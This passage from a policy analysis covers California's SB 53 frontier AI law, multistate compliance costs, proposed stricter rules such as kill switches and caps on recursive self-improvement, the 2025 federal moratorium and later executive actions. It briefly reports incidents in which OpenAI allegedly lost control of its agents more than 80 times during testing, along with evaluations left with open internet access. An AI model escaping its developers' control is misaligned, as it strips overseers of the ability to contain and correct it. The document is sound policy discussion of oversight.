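A Cal OES spokesperson defended the result to Mission Local, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That fairly describes a law about catastrophes, and reports of minor intrusions could overwhelm a small office. But an incident in which a developer loses control and nobody gets hurt can also warn the state of a danger before it causes harm. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face case. OpenAI, which opposed that bill,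 has since called for lawmakers to strengthen SB 53.

Voluntary disclosure has partly filled the gap. Bauer-Kahan expected OpenAI's promised account of the incident to be more useful to the state than a report under SB 53 would have been. But a company that reports voluntarily can choose how much to reveal. OpenAI limited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examining 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May that the company had not disclosed.

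The Carnegie report treats how to sort incident information as another basic choice in implementing the law, and argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In August, seven months after the law took effect, Cal OES was still drawing up its operating procedures for these reports. It may now be better prepared, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has joined the office. Another co-writer now works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

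### Employees as a source of evidence

An outsider can compare a framework with a system card, as the Midas Project did, but can't tell whether a company actually ran a test or restricted access to a model. California has no auditor who could check. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the September 2025 amendments removed that requirement. Employees are therefore the state's best source of evidence that a company has broken its commitments.

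SB 53's protections for safety staff have some force because an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company and recover legal fees, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out. But late amendments to the bill removed contractors from those protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted.

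The exclusion of contractors matters because AI companies use outside firms for some of their most sensitive tests. According to Guru's testimony, in Anthropic's three cases a partner organization was running the evaluation and had left internet access open by mistake. The people best placed to notice the mistake may have worked for the partner. Those workers could have reported it through Cal OES's public portal, but SB 53 would not have protected their jobs.

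Trade groups argued that California didn't need special whistleblower rules, because existing law already protects employees who report illegal conduct or unsafe working conditions. That argument is stronger now than when they made it, because SB 53 made it a violation of state law for a developer to break its own safety framework. An engineer outside the safety team who reports such a violation can probably rely on the general protections, though a contractor probably cannot. The trade groups also objected that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

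San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* suggested that New York's bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's, but New York later softened its act too. From 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly totals of reports made by California employees, which will give the first indication of whether anyone uses the law.

### Whether stricter enforcement would add delay

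Even if SB 53 is weakly enforced, developers are unlikely to be avoiding much delay by ignoring its duties. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be meeting most of them, since they publish frameworks and system cards, and they released models at short intervals while doing so. They may be neglecting the confidential summaries and incident reports, which nobody outside the state government can check. But neither requirement can legally hold up a release, so full compliance would take more staff time and cause hardly any delay.

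Promises about safeguards are different because keeping one can take a developer weeks. If California had been certain to penalize any breach in February, OpenAI would have had to install the disputed safeguards in GPT-5.3-Codex, hold the model back or revise its framework. Revising the framework would have been by far the fastest option. As long as companies can loosen their own rules this easily, stricter enforcement of SB 53 will mostly make them check and rewrite their frameworks more carefully. That might take lawyers a few days before a launch, partly while engineers are still testing.

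Heavier reporting would cost developers more money but would not necessarily delay their models. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the law had required a report on each of 80 such cases, and each report took 100 hours to investigate, write and check, the work would have taken 8,000 hours. That is a year's work for four full-time employees, or $2 million at the salary used above. Developers would file reports after the incidents, so reporting would delay a model only if the people writing the reports were also needed to finish the model.

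Court orders could have a much larger effect. OpenAI's representative told the August hearing that pausing the affected evaluations and redesigning the test environment had come "at no small expense to our evaluation research agenda". OpenAI chose those measures itself and decided when tests could resume. If the state wins its November lawsuit, a judge could impose similar restrictions and keep them in place longer than OpenAI would choose. The delay might far exceed anything SB 53 has caused, but it would come from unfair competition and public nuisance laws that California had long before it regulated frontier AI.

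## Multiple state regimes and the prospect of stricter rules

A large frontier developer spends little money and hardly any time complying with one state's law. Critics of state regulation worry more about many states passing laws, and about states that began with light rules making them stricter.

### The case against fifty rulebooks

In late 2025, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York were imposing their will on the rest of the country. They counted more than 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures, almost a quarter of them in those four states. Thierer had told a House subcommittee that September, at a hearing called *AI at a Crossroads*, that allowing a patchwork of state policies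 would be like the United States shooting itself in the foot at the start of a race with China.

Part of the complaint is about cost. States define terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "high-risk systems" differently, so a company may have to analyze the same product several times. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that meets California's rules on record-keeping and bias testing but still needs an impact assessment for Colorado and an independent bias audit for New York City.

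The other part is that a law passed in California can change which models people in Ohio can use, even though Ohioans have no vote there. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. It also argues that the bills then before California and New York risked violating the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from excessively burdening interstate commerce.

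Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), calls multiple state regimes the "50-state tollbooth problem." He compares them to tolls on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where each toll might be reasonable by itself but together they could make the journey hopelessly slow. The trade group CCIA (2026) warned on December 1 that inconsistent state frameworks raise compliance costs and create legal uncertainty, and it expects states to keep legislating in 2027.

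The complaints about cost and about who decides partly conflict. If a few big states effectively set national policy, a developer has one demanding set of rules to follow instead of fifty. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts roughly this outcome, with many frontier developers following the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. That would address much of the worry about cost, but Ohioans would still have no say in the rules.

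### Most of the bills concern something else

The number of AI bills is a poor measure of how much regulation frontier developers face. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in the 2026 session. Most bills fail, and few concern the training of frontier models.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Of the bills it classified, 2.9 percent were in its category for frontier and foundation models, which would be about six of the 210. Adding its separate "AI safety" category, at 5.4 percent, would bring the total to about 17.

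Frontier acts make up an even smaller share of enacted laws. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) counts roughly 100 AI laws enacted in 2025, while Fortune's article counts at least 145. Only California's and New York's were frontier acts, or 2 percent at most. In 2026 the most active subject was companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that 14 states had enacted laws on these or similar products by the middle of the year. Only Illinois added a frontier act.

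The cost figures in the patchwork argument also come from rules other than frontier AI laws. Fortune's article describes PerceptIn, a startup that closed after facing compliance costs of more than $344,000 per deployment project, over twice its research and development costs. It closed about two months before the article appeared in January 2026, so SB 53 wasn't yet in force. Frazier and Thierer cite a forecast that Colorado's AI law would cost more than 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output, but that law targets discrimination by automated systems. These figures may be good reasons to change employment or deployment rules, but they don't measure what a second frontier act costs.

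Many more states could pass frontier AI laws, though. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found bills on frontier models under consideration in at least a dozen states, and CSIS names Michigan and Massachusetts among the states with such bills.

### What a second state adds

*New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (Omaar, 2026) makes the version of the argument most relevant to frontier developers, because it compares New York's act with California's. Meeting one state's requirements doesn't satisfy the other's. New York sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and, unlike California, requires an ownership filing and fees. Omaar calls the result a "compliance tax" that moves money from safety research to administration.

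The table lists rough guesses of how much work New York's law would add in the first year for a large developer that already complies with SB 53.

| Task | What the developer can reuse from California | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Nearly everything, after lawyers check it against New York's wording | 80 |
| Transparency reports | Everything | 10 |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Everything, sent to a second agency | 20 |
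| Incident reports | The facts, but not the 15-day timetable | 100 |
| Disclosure statement, including owners | Nothing | 60 |
| Following the New York office's future rules | Nothing | 100 |
| **Total** | | **370** |

At $250 an hour, the rate for an employee who costs $500,000 a year, the extra work comes to $92,500. New York's fee could easily be higher. If the fee were $500,000, as in the earlier example, the second state would cost the developer about $590,000 a year. The deliberately high estimate for the first state was $5 million.

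Illinois's paperwork would cost a little less for a company that had already complied with New York's rules, since the two states' disclosure statements require much the same information. But Illinois would also require an audit, which has no equivalent in California. With a $1 million audit and another $500,000 fee, complying in Illinois would cost roughly $1.6 million.

Now suppose all 49 other states copied New York's act. The developer would pay $5 million for California, $4.5 million for the extra paperwork and $24.5 million in fees:

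*$5 million + 49 × ($92,500 + $500,000) ≈ $34 million*

That is 0.07 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion, but 6.8 percent for one with $500 million. The smaller company would have good reason to complain, mostly about fees. Its costs could be much higher if all fifty states worded their laws differently, because its lawyers could reuse less of their work from one state to the next.

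If every state copied the same law, a developer's expenses could add up, but the extra copies wouldn't delay its launches any further, because it can post one transparency report for all fifty states. A developer can also meet both New York's and California's reporting deadlines by reporting everywhere within 72 hours, even if Omaar is right that either California's window is inadequate or New York's shorter one is unnecessary. In McLaughlin's terms, the present acts collect a toll, which costs developers money but doesn't stop them from launching.

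A false statement about catastrophic risk on a company's website could violate all three acts, and each state could seek its own penalty. Courts in different states might also read the same words differently. If a New York court decided that a small update produced a "substantially modified" model and a California court disagreed, the developer would probably follow the New York reading everywhere.

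States could remove some of the duplication themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use. If the other states agreed to treat a report on that platform as filed with them, a developer could file once. The clauses that let states accept federal standards could also help, although Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that state officials keep broad discretion over which standards qualify.

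### Convergence, and what could reverse it

New York's 2026 amendment is the best evidence that states won't each write their own rules. Governor Hochul agreed to sign the original bill only if legislators amended it, and they introduced the amendment in January. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call the amendment a "remarkably rapid" example of the Sacramento Effect, California's influence on other states' laws, in *The new frontier*. It also weakens Omaar's objection that states fix provisional judgments in law, since New York replaced the law's text about three months after enacting it.

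Illinois also borrowed from both states, and its bill passed with nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. But Illinois added the audit. A state that starts from California's text can still add requirements, and the next state may copy them.

New York doesn't have to keep matching California, and its new office can write rules. Illinois's legislature can amend its act at any time. But California is the state most likely to create a new gap. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policies and says that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". If California tightens its law in 2027 and the other states don't follow, developers will again face different rules. If they do follow, the rules will be consistent but stricter,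 which could delay developers more than the present differences do.

### California's next rules

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks on AI developers. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent verification organizations, which can assess models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported the signings on September 11.

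These laws mainly regulate auditors and verification organizations. A week later, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies whether to require developers to use them, which suggests that SB 813 does not already do so. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027 for work under what appears to be the auditor law.

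The order also told the agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by November 16. It had to cover at least four ideas:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- having independent organizations verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works;
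- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control of the kind developers had recently reported.

Newsom had vetoed a kill-switch requirement in SB 1047 two years earlier. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes his change in position to growing public alarm after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Newsom also suggested a special legislative session.

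The recommendations came out on November 18 and went further than the order. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

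The order directs state agencies and places no duty on developers, so the legislature would have to turn the recommendations into statutes. That may happen soon, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra said that trust must come "through verification, not pinky promises", a fairly direct criticism of laws like SB 53 that rely on companies' own frameworks. Newsom also wants Congress to adopt the recommendations, or at least treat them as a floor.

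An ordinary California bill signed in September 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. The legislature could act sooner with a two-thirds vote or in a special session. Voters could also pass new rules by ballot initiative. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) describes a proposed initiative that would create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

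### Which proposals could delay a model

SB 53 lets a developer release a model as soon as it has published its report, unless its own framework forbids the release. Several of the November recommendations could make the developer wait for another party before releasing the model.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Could it delay training? | Could it delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of verification organizations (SB 813) | Law | No | No |
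| Registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Law | No | No |
| Baseline standards set by the state | Recommendation | Yes, if a training run must meet them | Yes |
| Independent testing at every stage | Recommendation | Yes, if training must wait for results | Yes |
| Wider incident reporting | Recommendation | No, unless it comes with a duty to pause | No, with the same exception |
| Verified shutdown procedures | Recommendation | Yes, if verification must come first | Yes |
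| Emergency shutdown orders | Recommendation | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, and they could withdraw a released model |
| Cap on recursive self-improvement | Recommendation | Yes | Indirectly, by slowing work on later models |

Independent testing would probably affect the most releases. If an outside tester needs four weeks and can start only when the developer's own tests are finished, every model comes out four weeks later. Putting testers inside the labs, as the September order suggested, would make it easier to run both sets of tests at the same time.

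A shortage of testers would lengthen delays. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model about every 45 days. If a single qualified team served both companies and spent 28 days on each model, it would receive 56 days of work every 45 days. Its queue would grow by 11 days each cycle, reaching about three months after a year. SB 813 and AB 1405 could reduce future delays if they help more competent evaluators enter the market before testing becomes compulsory. But News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do and where relying on them can go wrong.

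The tollbooth comparison also fits if states must approve a model before its release. Suppose ten states each had to give approval, and each finished on time 90 percent of the time. If delays in one state were independent of delays in the others, all ten would finish on time for only 35 percent of models (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The other 65 percent would be held up by at least one state. Developers wouldn't face these delays if the ten states only collected copies of a report.

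The effect of a cap on recursive self-improvement depends on how broadly California defines it. A rule against a model designing its successor with no human involved would still let engineers use AI for coding and experiments. A broader limit on automated research could slow developers considerably. If AI cut a project from 90 days to 60, banning that use would add a month. Newsroom America reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI described the report as including a ban on recursive self-improvement, while the governor's announcement refers to the power to impose a cap. An unused power would not delay developers directly, though they might still plan around it.

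Baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, according to the governor's summary, so they could reach companies that have no duties today, such as a startup that never trains a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations. Critics of the state patchwork worry about small firms, a concern that has little to do with SB 53 but would apply to a California law of this kind.

Some of the delay might happen without legislation. Kuang reports that several industry leaders endorsed a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September. If leading developers voluntarily start waiting for outside tests, a law requiring those tests would delay only competitors that had planned to skip them.

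A developer can estimate the expected delay from a law that might never pass by multiplying the length of the delay by the chance of facing it. A 30 percent chance of a four-week wait gives an expected delay of about eight days per model, far more than the transparency report seems likely to cause. In 2025, Bullock replied that worries about burdensome state laws were speculative. That is still true of SB 53, but the reply is weaker now that California's incoming governor has promised to act on a set of much stricter proposals.

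### Investment and location

Uncertainty about these proposals could burden AI companies before any passes. A company deciding in 2027 where to put researchers or a data center has to guess what the law will be in 2029. In an article calling for a single federal framework, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that state proposals like California's and New York's threaten AI investment. The available figures don't test this prediction well.

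Newsom's September order, for instance, notes that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California and presents the state's AI laws as proof that regulation and growth are compatible. But most of those companies chose California before SB 53 existed, and a count at one moment can't show whether the next company will go elsewhere. On the other side, Frazier and Thierer celebrated hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025, the same year that the state bills they feared were advancing. Investment might have been higher without those bills, but its size doesn't suggest that they deterred many investors.

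Better evidence would come from comparing hiring, new offices and data center plans in California with those in other states, before and after the rules changed. It is too early to do this for the November recommendations, which are less than three weeks old. A comparison before and after SB 53 would also be hard to interpret, because companies choose data center sites partly for cheap land and electricity.

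Moving to another state would do little to free a developer from its present duties, but it could help a developer avoid some of the newly proposed rules. If California capped automated research only in labs within the state, a developer could move the work to Texas and still sell the resulting model to Californians. The legislature could close the gap by applying the cap to any model offered in California, wherever it was built. That would remove the reason to move, but California would then be regulating research in Texas, which Perault and Ramaswamy say a state shouldn't do.

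## The 2025 moratorium and the executive actions against state laws

Before any state had a frontier AI law, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcement, but the bill became law on July 4 without the moratorium. If the moratorium had become law, Governor Newsom could still have signed SB 53 that September, but California could not have enforced it until July 2035.

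### The House's ban on enforcement

The moratorium barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper). An earlier draft didn't mention commerce (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the House added the phrase before the vote, along with an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties.

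*Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces the House text. The text's other exceptions mostly protected laws that make AI easier to deploy, for example by streamlining permits. A state could also keep enforcing a general law that treated AI the same way as other technology that does a comparable job.

SB 53 would not have qualified for any of these exceptions, because it requires documents only from AI developers and its penalties are civil. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* confirms that states could still have passed AI laws, but says they probably wouldn't have if they couldn't enforce them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that the provision aimed to nullify existing and future state efforts.

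The phrase "entered into interstate commerce" might have left a little of SB 53 enforceable. A model that a developer uses only internally has arguably not entered commerce, so California could have argued that it could still collect summaries of internal-use risk. Courts usually read "commerce" broadly, so this argument might well have failed. The whistleblower protections had a better chance of surviving, because they regulate how a company treats its staff.

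Because the moratorium exempted criminal laws, California could have made it a crime to publish a false safety framework and then enforced that provision. The exemption could therefore have pushed states toward harsher penalties, even though the moratorium was meant to lighten regulation.

The House version of the moratorium would have removed nearly all of SB 53's burden on a large developer without adding a federal duty, so almost no form of preemption could save more. But the savings would still have been small, because even the deliberately high estimate put compliance costs at $5 million a year, and any delay was probably a few days per model.

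The moratorium might not have stopped California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, because the state sued under unfair competition and nuisance laws that apply to every business. That lawsuit could delay models for much longer. Under the moratorium, OpenAI would presumably have argued that using those laws to decide how it tests models regulates AI.

### The Senate's broadband condition

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules don't allow budget bills to include provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune that the country "can't have a patchwork of 50 states", but he was unsure whether the House's moratorium could get through Senate procedure.

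The Senate text of June 5 dealt with this problem by making the moratorium a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending high-speed internet. Later drafts applied the condition only to states that took a share of $500 million in new broadband money.

Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise on June 29. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted general laws on subjects such as online child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day because she thought the exemptions didn't protect children and artists well enough.

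| Version | Mechanism | Could California have enforced SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| House, May 22, 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcement | No, until July 2035 |
| Senate, June 5 | Ten-year ban as a condition of BEAD money | Yes, by giving up about $1.9 billion |
| Senate, late June | Ten-year ban for states that take part of a new $500 million | Yes, by declining perhaps $22 million |
| Compromise, June 29 | Five-year ban with wider exemptions, for states that take part of the new money | Yes, by declining the same sum |

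California's BEAD allocation was about $1.86 billion, or 4.4 percent of the program. The same share of $500 million would be $22 million. Under any of the Senate versions, the state could have avoided the moratorium by giving up the funding.

Whether it would have done so under the June 5 text is less certain. The $1.86 billion was about 0.6 percent of one year's state budget, but rural Californians waiting for an internet connection would have borne the loss. Giving up the money, however, would have let the state keep all its AI laws, because the moratorium covered every kind. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

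Some conservatives thought the condition would have put pressure on the wrong states. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry argued that small conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". If they were right about the money, the Senate version would have had the least effect in California and New York, which went on to pass frontier acts. Cochrane's Fox News opinion piece, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* (2025), opposed the moratorium altogether.

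### What the 99–1 vote measured

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The vote to strike the moratorium overstates the opposition to preemption. Blackburn's withdrawal had already ensured that the provision would fail, and senators had little to gain from being on the losing side of a vote on child safety. Even Cruz, who had led the Senate effort, voted to strike it. A senator could also want federal rules to replace state ones but reject a moratorium that included no federal rules.

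The vote was still evidence that the moratorium lacked support. Republicans held 53 seats and needed only a simple majority, but they couldn't find the votes even for a version with a shorter term, wider exemptions and a condition that any state could decline. A standalone preemption bill would need 60 votes.

The House vote is also a poor measure of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on the whole budget bill, which passed 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted yes, later said that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

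House leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. President Trump called for one federal standard and urged Congress to pass it in that bill or a separate one. By early December the leaders had given up on using the defense bill for lack of support. They never settled on a public text, so nobody can say how the measure would have affected SB 53, which was then a month from taking effect.

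### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and instructs officials to act against state AI laws until Congress provides one.

The order could not displace SB 53 by itself, because an executive order only instructs federal officials, who can use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given them. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, notes that the order does not purport to preempt anything. It can affect a state law only if a court strikes the law down, an agency issues a binding rule that Congress authorized, or the state itself repeals, weakens or stops enforcing the law.

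A leaked draft from November had criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed version names only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Bullock took this as a sign that the administration might leave SB 53 alone, though he still thought the law would probably become a target.

| Instrument | Deadline | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
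| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; the department joined a suit against Colorado |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no list appears to be public |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed |
| Conditions on other grants | None | No known condition aimed at a frontier act |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline cannot start until the list appears |
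| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July; apparently not final |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | White House framework sent in March 2026 |

### The task force and the list

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order lets it challenge any state AI law that the attorney general considers unlawful, so the Commerce Department's missing list doesn't prevent a suit over SB 53. S&P Global Market Intelligence, however, described the list as the task force's road map. In *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*, the law firm Baker Botts likewise expected Commerce to identify laws first and the Justice Department to sue afterwards.

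Commerce must list, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 does not make models alter truthful outputs, but most of what it requires is disclosure, so an official who wanted to list it would rely on the second clause. S&P Global reported on a letter that urged the administration to list New York's RAISE Act.

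Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the list was more than a month overdue and that the delays were raising doubts about how forcefully the administration would follow through. The list would have no legal force against SB 53 by itself, but under the order, states on it are supposed to lose broadband money, and the FCC need not begin work until Commerce publishes the list.

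### Money as leverage

Bullock considers the funding conditions the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. They apply to what the Commerce Department calls non-deployment money, the part of BEAD funding that states won't spend on building networks. This money is estimated at more than $21 billion, about half the program. If the same proportion of California's funding were non-deployment money, the state could lose roughly $920 million.

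States would have a reasonable case against such a condition. Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not tell the Commerce Department to withhold it over unrelated policies. The order suggests the policies are related because a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects, but it's hard to see how a transparency report on an AI model would interfere with laying cable. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar condition from the Transportation Department, which had required states to help enforce immigration law in return for transport grants.

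The government has a better defense for broadband funding than it had for transport funding. The BEAD statute exempts the program's decisions from the usual law on arbitrary agency action, and in suits brought under the statute, courts can overturn decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that their claims fall outside these limits. A state that won might still wait years for its money.

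The administration has been slow to use this leverage. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported on March 6 that NTIA had postponed its guidance, including on which states were ineligible. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'*, California and Illinois were the only states still waiting for the agency to approve their spending plans. New York's plan had been approved despite the RAISE Act, which suggests that the other two states were not being punished for their AI laws.

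The order also directs every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary, so the conditions could put much more money at risk than the broadband funding. The statute governing each grant determines how much an agency could lawfully withhold.

The three states with frontier acts are among those best able to do without the money. Poorer states that are only considering such laws have more to lose. If the conditions ever take effect, they will probably do more to keep other states from passing frontier acts than to remove the existing three.

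The executive actions didn't deter New York, where Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. By June 2026, the Associated Press reported, states were increasingly legislating on AI while Congress had stalled, though legislators had moved toward narrower bills.

### The two agencies

The part of the order most relevant to SB 53 directs the FCC to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws. If that standard replaced the state duties, a developer's paperwork would shrink only by the difference between the state and federal requirements.

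The FCC probably lacks the power to preempt state AI laws. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications, which AI models are not, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old statutes. Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, studied the question and called such efforts "a Quixotic exercise in futility" (quoted in Bullock). A federal standard could still be useful without preempting state laws, because Cal OES could accept it for incident reports if it were equivalent to California's.

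The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 7, nearly four months late, with comments due by July 31. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) argued that a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers its model toward ideological goals, and that federal law impliedly preempts a state law to the extent that the two conflict.

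This theory fits SB 53 badly. The act doesn't require a model to produce particular outputs, and it prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the FTC would presumably also want to prevent. A company might train its model to refuse questions about making nerve agents in order to follow its safety framework, and some users would consider the refusal a distortion. But the company chose that safeguard itself, and it can avoid deceiving anyone by describing it openly, as SB 53 already encourages.

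Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, makes a similar point about transparency and risk-management laws in general, which "arguably can coexist with truthful disclosures to users". It also gives the FTC's best reply, that courts can find a state law preempted if it obstructs the purpose of a federal statute, even without a direct conflict. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, rejected the whole theory in its comment on the proposal. It argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate, and that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

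For now, the proposal gives companies more to analyze. Arnold & Porter warned that companies trying to reconcile state and federal obligations would face significant uncertainty until a court tests the legal theory.

### Would SB 53 survive in court?

Perault and Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, argue under the Commerce Clause that California burdens a national market in return for doubtful safety benefits. The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs affected. A state law is therefore not automatically invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere. The majority was mainly concerned with states that favor their own businesses. SB 53 doesn't do that, and many of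 the companies it regulates are Californian.

Challengers would have a better argument under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a court to strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Most of the justices in *Ross* were still willing to weigh burdens against benefits in some cases.

On the figures available, the burden looks too small for a *Pike* challenge to succeed. Suppose SB 53 costs six large developers $5 million each per year, or $30 million in total. It would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by three percentage points, ignoring deaths. If the law adds only $1 million to each developer's costs, a reduction of 0.6 points would be enough. Nobody knows whether the law achieves either reduction, so the challengers have some reason to doubt its benefits. But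 *Pike* requires more than doubt, and Bullock thinks a federal court is unlikely to replace a legislature's judgment about safety with its own. A state law that made developers wait for approval would be easier to challenge because its burden would be heavier.

The First Amendment claim is more serious. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against the state in two cases about compelled reports. In one, it upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children. In the other, it found that the company X was likely to win its challenge to a law requiring social media companies to report how they handle content such as hate speech. SB 53 also makes companies write about the dangers of their products, and a developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is a contested idea and that the state can't force it to comment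 on it.

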